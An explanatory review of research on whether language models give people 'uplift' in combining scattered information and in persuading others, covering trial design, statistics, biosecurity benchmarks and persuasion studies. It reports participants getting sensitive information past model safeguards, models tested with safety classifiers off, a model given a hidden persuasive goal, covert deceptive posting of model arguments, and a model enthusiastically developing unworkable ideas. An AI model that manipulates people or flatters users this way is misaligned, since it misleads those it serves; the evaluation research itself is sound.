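# Do language models help people combine scattered information and persuade others? The evidence on uplift

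## What does uplift mean, and how is it measured?

In research on artificial intelligence (AI), uplift is the difference between what people can do with a language model and what similar people can do without one. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to answer questions, write and hold a conversation. The best-known products built on language models are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers have measured uplift in programming, legal work, medicine and teaching. Two abilities, synthesis and persuasion, get particular scrutiny because they are useful for bad purposes as well as good ones. Synthesis means finding relevant facts in many places, reconciling them and drawing a conclusion that no single source states. Persuasion means changing what people believe, prefer or do through communication.

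Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, raised the worry about synthesis with a US Senate subcommittee. He said that some steps in using biology to cause harm require knowledge a person cannot find on Google or in textbooks. His company, Anthropic, which makes Claude, had spent six months with biosecurity experts testing whether models could supply that knowledge. The models could fill in some of the steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from the pace of progress, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years unless developers added safeguards. Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND, had raised similar concerns in Senate testimony in March 2023.

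Amodei gave no scores and described no comparison group, so his testimony does not show how much further someone gets with a model than with a search engine and the same amount of time. He also did not separate missing pieces that nobody has written down, which include much laboratory skill, from those that a patient expert could assemble from published sources. Synthesis concerns the second kind, and a model may be good at it while adding little to what a beginner can do in a laboratory.

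Persuasion draws on some of the same abilities as combining scattered information. A model that argues well about immigration policy does so largely by retrieving relevant facts and delivering them fast. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) traced models' advantage over champion debaters to the quantity of information the models can put into a conversation. The overlap is limited, however. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that information changed people's attitudes but found no sign that it moved them to act. Both abilities can also be used for good or harm. Reasoning that helps a student plan a vaccine experiment could help someone who wants to start an outbreak, and a conversation can lead a person into a conspiracy theory or out of one.

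### Three scores

Organisations use "uplift" in conflicting ways, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects several of them. RAND uses the term for any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models, uses it for help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks. OpenAI seldom uses the term and has applied it to improvement between model versions, with no human user involved. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want safety tests to centre on "harmful capability uplift", the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow.

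In the definitions that involve a user, uplift is the result with the model minus the result that would have occurred without it. That difference can be zero, or even negative, because a model can slow people down or mislead them. For this reason, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call "human uplift study" a misnomer in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*.

An invented example shows three success rates that get confused. Two hundred novices, people with little or no training in the field, attempt a technical task. Half can use search engines and websites, and 20 of those 100 succeed. The other half can also use a language model, and 30 succeed. Researchers then give the model the same task 100 times with no human user, and it succeeds 60 times.

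| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 30 − 20 | 10 percentage points (pp) |
| Ratio | 30 ÷ 20 | 1.5 |
| Odds ratio | (30 ÷ 70) ÷ (20 ÷ 80) | about 1.7 |
| Share of the model's lead that users captured | (30 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20) | 25% |
| Team against its stronger member | 30 ÷ 60 | 0.5 |

All five figures describe the same experiment. Odds are successes divided by failures, and when success is fairly common, the odds ratio is noticeably larger than the plain ratio of success rates. A reader who takes the odds ratio of 1.7 to mean "70% more likely to succeed" overstates the gain, which is 50%. Ratios and differences can also disagree about which of two gains is larger. A rise from 1 success in 100 to 3 triples the rate but adds only 2 pp, while a rise from 60 to 80 adds 20 pp but has a ratio of only 1.33.

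Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it has no units, so it can be compared across tasks that researchers score differently. It works less well when nobody in the control group succeeds. The ratio is then infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has made an incapable person capable. In a small study, this can happen by chance. If the true success rate without a model is 20%, a control group of ten will have no successes about one time in nine. Readers can check for this more quickly from the raw counts than from any ratio.

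The model-alone score causes the most confusion. The model scored 60 by itself, but beginners using it rose only from 20 to 30, a quarter of the available gain, perhaps because they asked poor questions, distrusted right answers or could not tell them from wrong ones. The 60 therefore overstates how much the model helped these users, while the 10-point rise understates how much it could help. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools, training or practice. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, which points to weak elicitation by the users.

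Vaccaro and colleagues ask for all three scores in every study, partly to catch cases where the "assisted" person just passes on what the model wrote. They also define a synergy ratio, the last line of the table, which exceeds 1 only when the person and model together beat whichever of them is better alone. Requiring a ratio above 1 is too strict for judging risk, because a novice who scores 30 with the model and would have scored 20 without it has still improved, even though the model alone would have scored higher.

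In most persuasion experiments, researchers instruct a model to argue for a position, and a participant chats with it. The participant is the audience, and nobody plays the campaigner or fraudster who would gain an ability, so the result is a model-alone score. This score is relevant to uplift because a campaigner could use the same model in the same way. But a strict test of uplift gives the model to people who are trying to persuade others and compares them with persuaders who have no model.

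### What the comparison group does instead

Researchers can't observe the same person both with and without a model at the same moment, so they compare groups. Comparing people who already use models with people who don't would be less reliable, because keen users may be younger, more skilled or more motivated. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign access at random. The groups then differ in skill and motivation only by chance, so a gap in results larger than chance would plausibly produce is evidence that access caused it. The trial estimates the effect of having access to the model, so participants who ignore it still count in the model group.

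The size of the gap depends on what the control group is allowed to use. A control group working from memory would make almost any tool look powerful. Studies of synthesis therefore use an internet-only control group, whose members may consult search engines and websites but no language model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) enforced this restriction in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* by giving participants laptops that blocked language models on the device and on the network. Participants could still use Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, and could read discussion forums but not post to them.

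In red-teaming, testers try to draw dangerous output from a model. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that testers usually stop when the harmful text appears, without comparing it with what a motivated person could have found through an ordinary search.

Persuasion studies can mislead if the control group does nothing, because people's answers may shift simply from being asked the same question twice or from chatting with a computer for ten minutes. An active control rules out these explanations by having its members chat with a model about an unrelated, neutral topic. Hackenburg's teams used active controls in both the contest with debaters and the petition experiments, and they report the effect as the difference between people who had the persuasive chat and people who had the neutral one.

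Other studies use different comparisons, so their figures measure different things. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gave its control group information cards that favored one side, so its figures show how much further a conversation moves people than one-sided reading does. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) compares the model with human persuaders, and reports that AI conversations had 65% of the effect of human ones. A model could persuade less than humans do and still move opinion much more than a neutral chat would.

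### How large and how certain

In attitude studies, participants usually rate their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. If people who talked with the persuasive model average 55 afterwards and the control group averages 50, the effect is 5 points. To compare studies with different scales, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. With a standard deviation of 25, an effect of 5 points is 0.2 standard deviations, which places the average treated person at about the 58th percentile of the control group. An average effect of 5 points could mean that everyone shifted by 5 points, or that one person in ten shifted by 50 and the rest did not move.

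*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, provides a real example of this conversion. In a version where the model supplied facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade, belief fell by 11.62 points, or 0.57 standard deviations, from before the conversation to after it. Dividing 11.62 by 0.57 gives a standard deviation of about 20 points.

Every such estimate is uncertain, and a confidence interval shows how much. If researchers repeated a study 100 times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95 of those intervals would contain the true value. For the invented trial, with 20 and 30 successes in groups of 100, the interval around the 10 pp difference runs from about −2 to 22 pp. The result is therefore consistent with the model having no effect and with it doubling the success rate. With 400 people in each group and the same proportions,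 the interval would narrow to between 4 and 16 pp.

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect. If the true effect is a rise from 20% to 30%, a trial with 100 people per group has a power of a little under 40% at the usual significance threshold, and researchers would need about 290 per group to reach 80%. Few uplift studies are that large. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 studies, which ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. A study of median size, split into two groups of 55, would detect that rise less than one time in four, so a finding of "no significant difference" would provide almost no information about whether the effect exists.

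Methodologists disagree about how to respond. The usual threshold for significance is a p-value of 0.05, which means that if the model made no difference, a gap at least as large as the observed one would turn up 5% of the time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends 0.005 for new claims, arguing that false positives in a young field set bad precedents. Vaccaro and colleagues are more concerned about false negatives, because missing a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe would do more harm than a false alarm. They keep 0.05 but ask for 95% power, and they want anyone who claims a model is safe to show that its effect lies within limits set in advance. In the invented trial, either the 0.005 threshold or 95% power would on its own raise the required group size from 290 to nearly 500.

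*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a trial run of a laboratory protocol with volunteers and concludes that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies and that detailed description works better. This is reasonable for a pilot, because watching ten beginners shows where they get stuck. But a company deciding whether to release a model also needs some estimate of how often the model gets beginners past that point, which watching ten of them cannot provide.

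Some of the disagreement goes away once researchers say how large an effect would matter. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning studies around the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, and give a fivefold gain as an example. With about 80 people per group, a trial would have 95% power to detect a fivefold increase from 5 successes in 100 to 25. Small trials can therefore rule out very large effects, but they are unlikely to detect moderate ones.

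*Principles and Guidelines* also gives a template for claims that stay within the evidence. For the invented trial, the claim would read roughly as follows: among novices attempting this task, access to this model raised the success rate by an estimated 10 percentage points (95% interval −2 to 22) compared with internet access alone, during the study period. Extending the claim to experts, other tasks or later models needs more evidence.

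### Persuasion and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) uses "persuasion" to cover two ways of changing someone's attitude, rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers evidence and argument that the listener can inspect and reject. Manipulation deceives people or bypasses their reasoning, for instance by exploiting a known bias. Showing someone how savings grow over thirty years is rational persuasion, but frightening them with an invented deadline is manipulation, even if the savings plan is good.

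Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. The process is always harmful, even when the manipulation fails, because it subverts a person's capacity to decide. Whether the outcome is also harmful depends on whether the person changes a belief or action to their own detriment. *A Mechanism-Based Approach* notes that honest argument can also have bad outcomes when the listener lacks important information. The EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

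In nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, Akbulut and colleagues counted how often a language model used manipulative cues and separately measured how much participants' beliefs and behaviour changed. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the size of the change. The researchers called the second measure "persuasive efficacy" because a shift on a belief scale may come from honest argument, manipulative cues or both. If a study reports only that a model moved opinion by 10 points, readers can't tell which of these caused the shift.

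Some cases are hard to classify as either rational persuasion or manipulation. In one of Akbulut's conditions, the model had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive or invent misinformation. Everything it wrote might be true, but its hidden goal would still violate the transparency that the same researchers require of rational persuasion. A message full of wrong figures is also hard to classify, because it looks like evidence but deceives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that manipulation is hard to separate from legitimate influence, so its chapter on manipulation also covers kinds of persuasion that some readers would consider neutral or beneficial.

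### From test scores to real events

Evidence about synthesis varies in how directly it measures whether models help people combine scattered information. Benchmarks are the least direct. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, usually given to the model alone. Benchmarks are easy to rerun on each new model, and the results can be impressive. According to METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A good score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not whether a person can get it out and use it.

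Expert-graded plans come closer to measuring uplift than benchmarks do, because real users take part. Participants write a plan for a technical project, with or without a model, and specialists grade it. A plan can read well and still fail in practice, so hands-on trials have people carry out the work. The largest such trial in biology, by Hong and colleagues, found much less uplift than most experts had expected from the benchmark scores.

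Real incidents are the most relevant kind of evidence, and benchmarks the least. If investigators establish that someone used a model to do harm, the task was clearly realistic. But an incident can be weaker than a trial as proof of cause, because it has no control group and the culprit might have managed without the model. A year without incidents is also hard to interpret, since it might mean that nobody tried.

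For persuasion, the easiest evidence to collect comes from judges who rate how convincing a text is, or from other models that play the listener. Neither method measures whether a person changed their mind. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) compares two results for the model GPT-4o. Contractors who rated its written arguments put it at about the 78th percentile of people on a Reddit debating forum. When researchers from Zurich covertly posted its arguments on that forum, it ranked at the 98th percentile by its success in changing users' minds. The tasks differed, and the accounts used on the forum lied about who they were, so the gap doesn't prove that the judges were wrong. But it does suggest that ratings are an unreliable measure of persuasive effect and can underestimate it.

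Measured attitude change is the most common form of evidence. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), for example, participants rated political statements before and after a conversation, and the researchers compared their final opinions with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. Real behaviour is harder to fake than a stated opinion, but data on it is harder to collect. The petition experiments counted a signature only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and an email address.

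Hackenburg and colleagues used the petition experiments to test whether effects on attitudes predict effects on behaviour. Across 15 combinations of model and prompt, the effect on support for a petition had essentially no correlation with the effect on signing it (r = 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). A second experiment with eight persuasion strategies gave a correlation of 0.18, which is also indistinguishable from zero with only eight points. Ranking methods of persuasion by attitude change may therefore give the wrong order for anyone who wants votes or donations.

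The last type of evidence is field results, which show how people respond when nobody has recruited them and they are free to leave. Field results reflect the competition for attention that experiments remove, but without an experiment, researchers can seldom tell what the same audience would otherwise have done.

### How a study can mislead

Several common faults in uplift studies make models look less useful than they are, and the most obvious is that the models tested are soon out of date. METR counted four new frontier models (those at the leading edge of capability) that companies launched while the laboratory trial was running in the summer of 2025. The trial's results appeared in February 2026. Researchers can run a benchmark on new models in an afternoon, but a trial needs new participants, and this one cost $1.9 million. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using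 them to check what benchmarks predict. Vaccaro and colleagues would go further and estimate uplift for new models from their benchmark scores, with human trials as spot checks. This would require a stable link between benchmark scores and uplift, which researchers have yet to establish.

Weak elicitation, where participants don't draw out the model's full abilities, also lowers measured uplift. All participants in the laboratory trial had four hours of training in using models, but METR reports that 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, even though images might have helped the model diagnose a failing experiment. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, reports that most of the specialists interviewed for it want participants in safety tests to have AI training or experience. It adds that access to several models may help, since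 participants can use one to check another's work.

How much coaching participants should get depends on what the study is meant to measure. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that studies often conflate how well people use AI now with how well they would use it after a few years of practice. Untrained users are the right sample for estimating what a typical student gains this year, but not for estimating what a determined attacker might achieve later.

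Researchers must also choose whether to test models with their safeguards on. Companies train models to decline dangerous requests, so a trial with public models measures the model and its safeguards together. Hong and colleagues came closer to measuring capability by using models with the safety classifiers switched off. In Zhang's study, however, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Safeguards can also change during a study. One interviewee in the study by Paskov and colleagues described a model that began to refuse more requests after an update. The model's name stayed the same, and the researchers could no longer access the earlier version.

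Measured uplift can also shrink if people in the control group use AI anyway. If one in five control participants in the invented trial secretly used a model and benefited as much as the treatment group, the control score would rise from 20 to 22 and the measured uplift would fall from 10 pp to 8 pp. Hong and colleagues asked about this at the end of their trial. Four of the 76 people in the internet-only group admitted to occasional use, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

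In software, the problem has gone beyond cheating. The essay *Cyborg evals* quotes METR's February 2026 report that 30% to 50% of surveyed developers were keeping some tasks out of its study because they did not want to do them without AI. AI may well help most on those tasks. The essay proposes comparing people who have the current model with people who have the next one. This is practical, but it measures only the difference in uplift between the two models, not the total uplift from AI.

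Small studies miss real effects, and when they do find one, chance has usually made it look larger than it is. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, including two laboratory studies with 8 and 10 participants. Across the social and behavioural sciences, repeat studies typically find effects less than half as large as the originals, which *Principles and Guidelines* cites as a reason for caution. Of nine public evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues tabulate, four do not report their sample size, and only one released its data.

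Graders also introduce error. Two specialists may mark the same plan differently because they disagree about which steps are hard. If the disagreement is random, it widens the confidence interval. If graders recognise and reward a model's fluent style, the score rises without any gain in substance, so careful studies don't tell graders which group produced the work. Studies can seldom hide the treatment from participants, since people know whether they are talking to a model. Paskov and colleagues warn that participants' expectations about AI may affect how they perform.

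Both kinds of study also test less than their conclusions suggest. Researchers recruit students because they cannot recruit terrorists. They also have to pick only one route to a goal. One of Paskov's interviewees remarked that finding no uplift on that route does not rule it out on others.

Persuasion experiments probably overestimate real-world effects, because researchers pay participants for their attention. Participants in the petition experiments talked with the model for about seven minutes on average, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily get unpaid people to engage this much at scale. Participants in the *Levers* experiments could collect their fixed fee after two exchanges but stayed for an average of seven, over nine minutes, so at least some of them wanted to keep talking. However, they had already agreed to take part in a study, unlike a voter who comes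 across a campaign's chatbot while scrolling.

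## Can a model by itself combine information scattered across many sources?

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, argued that published research contains discoveries nobody has noticed. One group of specialists may publish half of an argument and another group the other half. If neither reads the other's journals, nobody draws the conclusion, even though both halves are public. Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge".

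Swanson's best-known example concerns Raynaud's syndrome, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up in the cold. One set of medical papers reported that people with Raynaud's tend to have unusually thick blood, platelets (the cells that start clots) that clump too easily, and vessels that narrow too readily. A separate set of papers, on diet, reported that fish oil thins the blood, makes platelets less likely to clump, and helps vessels relax. The two sets almost never cited each other, and Swanson found no earlier proposal to treat Raynaud's with fish oil. But anyone who read both could see that fish oil might help these patients, because it counteracts several of their abnormalities.

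That reasoning only yields a hypothesis. If thick blood were a side effect of Raynaud's and not one of its causes, thinning it would not help the patient's fingers. Doctors in Albany, New York, tested the idea in a double-blind trial, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), which randomly assigned 32 patients to fish oil or an olive-oil placebo. Swanson quotes their conclusion that fish oil "may improve tolerance to cold exposure and delay the onset of vasospasm". The result is encouraging, but a trial of 32 patients is too small to settle the question.

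The three parts of synthesis are levels here, each harder than the last. Collecting meant finding the papers in both fields. Reconciling meant deciding how far to trust each paper and whether the papers were about the same thing, since a result in healthy volunteers may not hold for patients. Inferring meant connecting fish oil to Raynaud's. With a tool that only collected papers, Swanson would still have had to notice that connection himself.

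### From search to a cited answer

A language model without a search tool answers from what it learned in training, and it can produce a plausible reference to a paper that doesn't exist. In one set of tests, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, made up 78% to 90% of its citations, according to UW-Madison Data Science's *OpenScholar*. Developers responded by having models look up information before answering.

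OpenScholar, a system from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington, searches 45 million open-access papers for passages relevant to a question. Its model then drafts an answer, citing passages to support its claims. It criticises the draft, searches again for whatever is missing, and revises. Nature Asia (2026) reports that OpenScholar's answers were more helpful than those of human experts about 50% to 70% of the time, although OpenScholar's developers say that such systems can't fully automate the work. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, OpenScholar was 6.1% more correct than GPT-4o and 5.5% more correct than PaperQA2, a literature-reading agent from the research organisation FutureHouse.

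These systems and the tests used with them are now outdated. FutureHouse's *LAB-Bench*, a set of 2,457 biology questions, included a section in which models had to extract an answer from the scientific literature, a task that mostly involves collecting information rather than combining it.

In 2024 Treutlein and colleagues tested inference more directly in *Connecting the Dots*. They trained a model only on distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then say that the unnamed city was Paris and answer questions about it, although no training document had identified it. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models, but it showed that a model can sometimes combine facts from separate training documents without being given them together.

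Today's "deep research" agents run the same loop as OpenScholar with more freedom. They choose which directions to pursue, search the open web as well as journals, and may repeat the loop dozens of times before writing a long report.

### Coverage, citation and conclusion

Researchers score agents differently depending on whether a question has a single right answer. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) counts a search task as successful when the final answer matches the reference answer. For long reports, it uses a benchmark that grades comprehensiveness, insight and adherence to instructions, and separately measures the percentage of citations that support the claims they are attached to.

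Coverage measures how well the papers an agent collects match those experts chose. Suppose experts writing a survey cited 100 papers, and an agent asked to cover the same topic lists 70 papers, of which 21 are among the experts' 100. Its recall is 21% (21 of 100) and its precision is 30% (21 of 70). The best real scores in *TaxoBench* (2026) were close to these. Of the seven agents tested, OpenAI's o3 had the highest recall at 20.92%, and Grok had the highest precision at 29.35%. In a retest, three newer agents reached at most 25.14% recall, mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision.

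An expert's reference list is a debatable standard for judging a model, even one that misses three-quarters of the papers on it. Experts cite colleagues, classics and whatever they happened to read, and two experts surveying the same field would produce different lists. Missing papers matter mainly if they would have changed the conclusion, and recall doesn't measure that.

*DRBench Pro* (2026) comes closer by comparing each report with a tree of knowledge. Breadth is how many of the main branches a report covers, and depth is how far it follows each chain of related points. The overall score is the geometric mean, the square root of breadth times depth. A report with 0.9 for breadth and 0.4 for depth therefore gets 0.6, the same as a report with 0.6 for both, even though the first covers more branches in less depth. The 16 agents tested ranked considerably differently on breadth than on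 depth. Swanson's discovery needed both, because he had to look into a second field and then follow it down to the behaviour of platelets.

Citations are harder to judge than they look because a link may lead to a real paper that doesn't support the sentence. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) gives this as a reason to check each claim against its source again. Small checking programs can now do this about as well as large models, at a fraction of the cost.

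Citation scores also can't assess the third level, inferring a conclusion that no source states, because there is no source to cite for it. A checker can confirm that fish oil thins blood and that Raynaud's patients have thick blood, but it will find no support for the inference that fish oil may help Raynaud's, which is the most valuable claim of the three. An agent can therefore raise its citation score by leaving that inference out.

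### Inference or memory?

Testing whether a model can infer a conclusion from scattered sources requires a conclusion that wasn't in its training data. A modern model that suggests fish oil for Raynaud's is repeating a textbook example of such an inference. Researchers therefore try to hide the answer from the model, with varying success.

OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduces MedChemBench, a set of 99 problems drawn from 117 papers and patents. For most problems, the model is given what a team of chemists knew at some point in a project: the disease target, the compounds made so far and some of the results. In one problem, it must predict how three related compounds will behave, and the graders compare its predictions with later measurements. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, earned 84.5% of the available credit, while an earlier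 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, earned 58.2%. But the later measurements are in published papers, so a model's training data might have included some of them.

Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, avoided this by using private records from drug discovery and genomics laboratories. (FutureHouse's benchmark of a similar name is unrelated.) In each of 20 tasks, an agent received the records that existed when a laboratory had to decide what to do next. Graders compared its proposal with the laboratory's actual decision on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted the earlier experiments well but seldom chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge but had failed to apply it.

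We can't attribute the gap between 84.5% and 40.8% to memory alone, because the two tests cover different work and are scored differently. Reilly and colleagues also reworked any task that a model passed too easily, which lowers scores. A sensible experiment would also lose marks if the laboratory happened not to choose it. With only 20 tasks, the 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra runs from 34% to 48%.

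OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), describes a cleaner design. OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly, and asked the model how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. The model could not have read the answers anywhere, but 21 results are too few to tell two good models apart.

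The closest modern parallel to the fish-oil case comes from OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025). GPT-5 proposed changes to a routine laboratory method on a harmless test system, human scientists carried them out, and the results went back to the model. Over several rounds, it arrived at a combination of two proteins. Biologists had long understood each protein's properties, but to OpenAI's knowledge nobody had used the two together in a laboratory method. Either protein alone made the method worse, while the pair improved it 2.6-fold. The headline figure of 79-fold came mostly from a second, much simpler change. Reaching this result took experiments as well as knowledge of the literature. Scientists tried 44 variants of the reaction, and many promising improvements shrank on retesting.

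Models have done less well at open-ended invention. OpenAI asked two experts in pandemic science to test GPT-6.2 Astra without its biological safeguards, using deliberately short and general prompts. According to Turner, they reported that the model struggled to combine known biological concepts into anything new. Two testers using such simple prompts can't establish the limit of what the model could do, but the contrast with the GPT-5 experiment makes sense, because GPT-5 had a definite target, a number to improve and new data after each attempt.

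### Virology questions and DNA design

Biosecurity specialists rely heavily on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment and how to fix it. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, designed the questions to require knowledge that virologists pick up at the bench and seldom write down in one place. About three dozen experts answered portions of the test and averaged 22%, while the latest models in the first half of 2026 scored 55% to 61%, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The models' scores are about as good as those of teams of leading virologists.

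The newest result is similar. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, some three points above GPT-6 Astra. It also scored about 61% on a revised version of the test that SecureBio made harder to pass by shortcuts, so clues in the wording probably don't explain the result. It did worse than earlier models on two other biology tests. Less prominent models are not far behind. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a score of 52% for a model named Beam, which tied with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro for third out of 13.

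The experts scored 22% on a test that gives credit only for an exact match, so an expert who gets most of an answer right scores zero. Experts in a real laboratory can also rerun a step, use a microscope or ask a colleague. The comparison shows that models answer more hard written questions correctly than experts do, which is impressive, but it doesn't show that models are nearly three times as good at fixing failed experiments.

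Questions with fixed answers also don't test planning. RAND's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026) tested whether eight models could design DNA segments, work with a machine that makes DNA and write laboratory instructions. The targets were harmless or incomplete. To succeed, a model had to work out for itself which requirements applied and satisfy them all at once, so it had to combine knowledge as well as recall it. All eight produced biologically coherent designs in at least some attempts.

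*Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026) reports that models from before GPT-5 regularly missed a requirement, while GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro reliably passed every check, including expert review. Scientists built one design, for a harmless gene, and it worked after small changes to the model's laboratory instructions. The study covered only one method of assembling DNA and did not test people working with models.

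### Where models still fail

Search has made invented sources rarer but hasn't eliminated them. In Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), OpenScholar's developers say that general-purpose systems still cite irrelevant work or make sources up. A misread source is harder for a user to catch than an invented one, because the source exists and the user has to open it to find the error.

A model can fail to reconcile its sources even when it cites them accurately. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a molecular biologist graded several models' reports on how a technique for preparing patient samples works. Two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, received 85% at their highest settings. Claude Opus 5 received 75% because, although its facts were accurate, it missed inconsistencies in one of its sources. The ranking means little, since it rests on one question and one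 grader, but checking citations would not catch this kind of error, because a report can accurately cite a paper that is itself inconsistent.

Models can also give too much weight to the user's ideas. The Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's evaluators found that when experts proposed an unworkable idea, the model often developed it enthusiastically instead of redirecting them. A model that always accepts the user's idea is not weighing it against the other evidence.

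Raw data poses a different problem because it is messier than published results. The charts and images in a scientific paper are usually chosen because they show something clearly, but everyday laboratory work also produces failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret such data directly. OpenAI reports improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra but also describes areas where models fall short. A related benchmark in OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) tests whether an agent can tell a biological pattern from noise and decide whether the data can answer the question. Mistakes in interpreting data affect every later step. A model that misreads a failed experiment as a success will combine that false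 result with good evidence, even if the rest of its reasoning is sound.

### What a model-alone score means for a user

A high score shows what a model knows, but Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, considers trials with people much more informative about biosecurity risk. Benchmark questions are clearly worded and include the relevant details, whereas a beginner whose experiment has failed must first notice the failure, then work out which details matter and describe them. SecureBio's 61% score also excludes questions the model refused to answer, so it measures the model's knowledge rather than the help available through a public product with its safeguards on.

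The user then has to judge the reply. A model that is right 61% of the time also gives many wrong answers, which a beginner can't easily tell from the right ones. If a project depended on five such answers, and errors were independent, the chance of getting all five right would be about 8%. The odds are better in real projects, because most questions are easier than these and a failed step gives the user a reason to ask again. Still, novices using models scored only 28% on the virology test, and Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that models frequently gave wrong advice during the 2025 laboratory trial.

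An expert working with a model may do better than the model's own score suggests. In Reilly and colleagues' tests, a single sentence pointing to the right consideration could get the agent to use knowledge it had failed to use. An experienced scientist can often supply that sentence and reject a bad answer, but a beginner usually can't do either.

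## Do people answer technical questions and write plans better with a model than with the internet alone?

The first two trials to test this on a serious scale appeared in January 2024, and neither found a clear benefit from using a model. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND recruited 12 teams of three, a mix of experts and beginners, to role-play attackers planning a biological attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model. The teams had seven weeks, after which specialists graded how workable their plans were. Compared with the internet-only teams, teams with one of the models scored slightly lower and teams with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was significant. The plans had serious flaws with or without a model.

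Each team produced one plan, so each condition had only four results, and the study could have detected only a very large effect. Refusals also hindered the teams, which used public models with their safeguards on. Participants complained that the models would not answer.

OpenAI's trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, was larger. It randomly assigned 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students to work with the internet alone or with the internet and GPT-4. OpenAI gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 that would not refuse dangerous questions. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. For completeness, the differences were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these gains was statistically significant.

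That result is less reassuring than it sounds. With 25 people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. If the scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, that is a gap of 1.6 points, nearly twice the largest one OpenAI measured. All four estimates were positive, which is consistent with a real benefit too small for the trial to confirm.

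### Eight sets of biology tasks

Zhang and colleagues ran a much broader trial with the models of mid-2025. They gave 57 biology novices eight sets of tasks, from multiple-choice questions with a 90-minute limit to a design problem with a 13-hour limit. The model group could switch freely between several models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The control group searched the web with Google's AI summaries turned off. Every half hour, participants wrote down their best answer so far and how confident they were in it.

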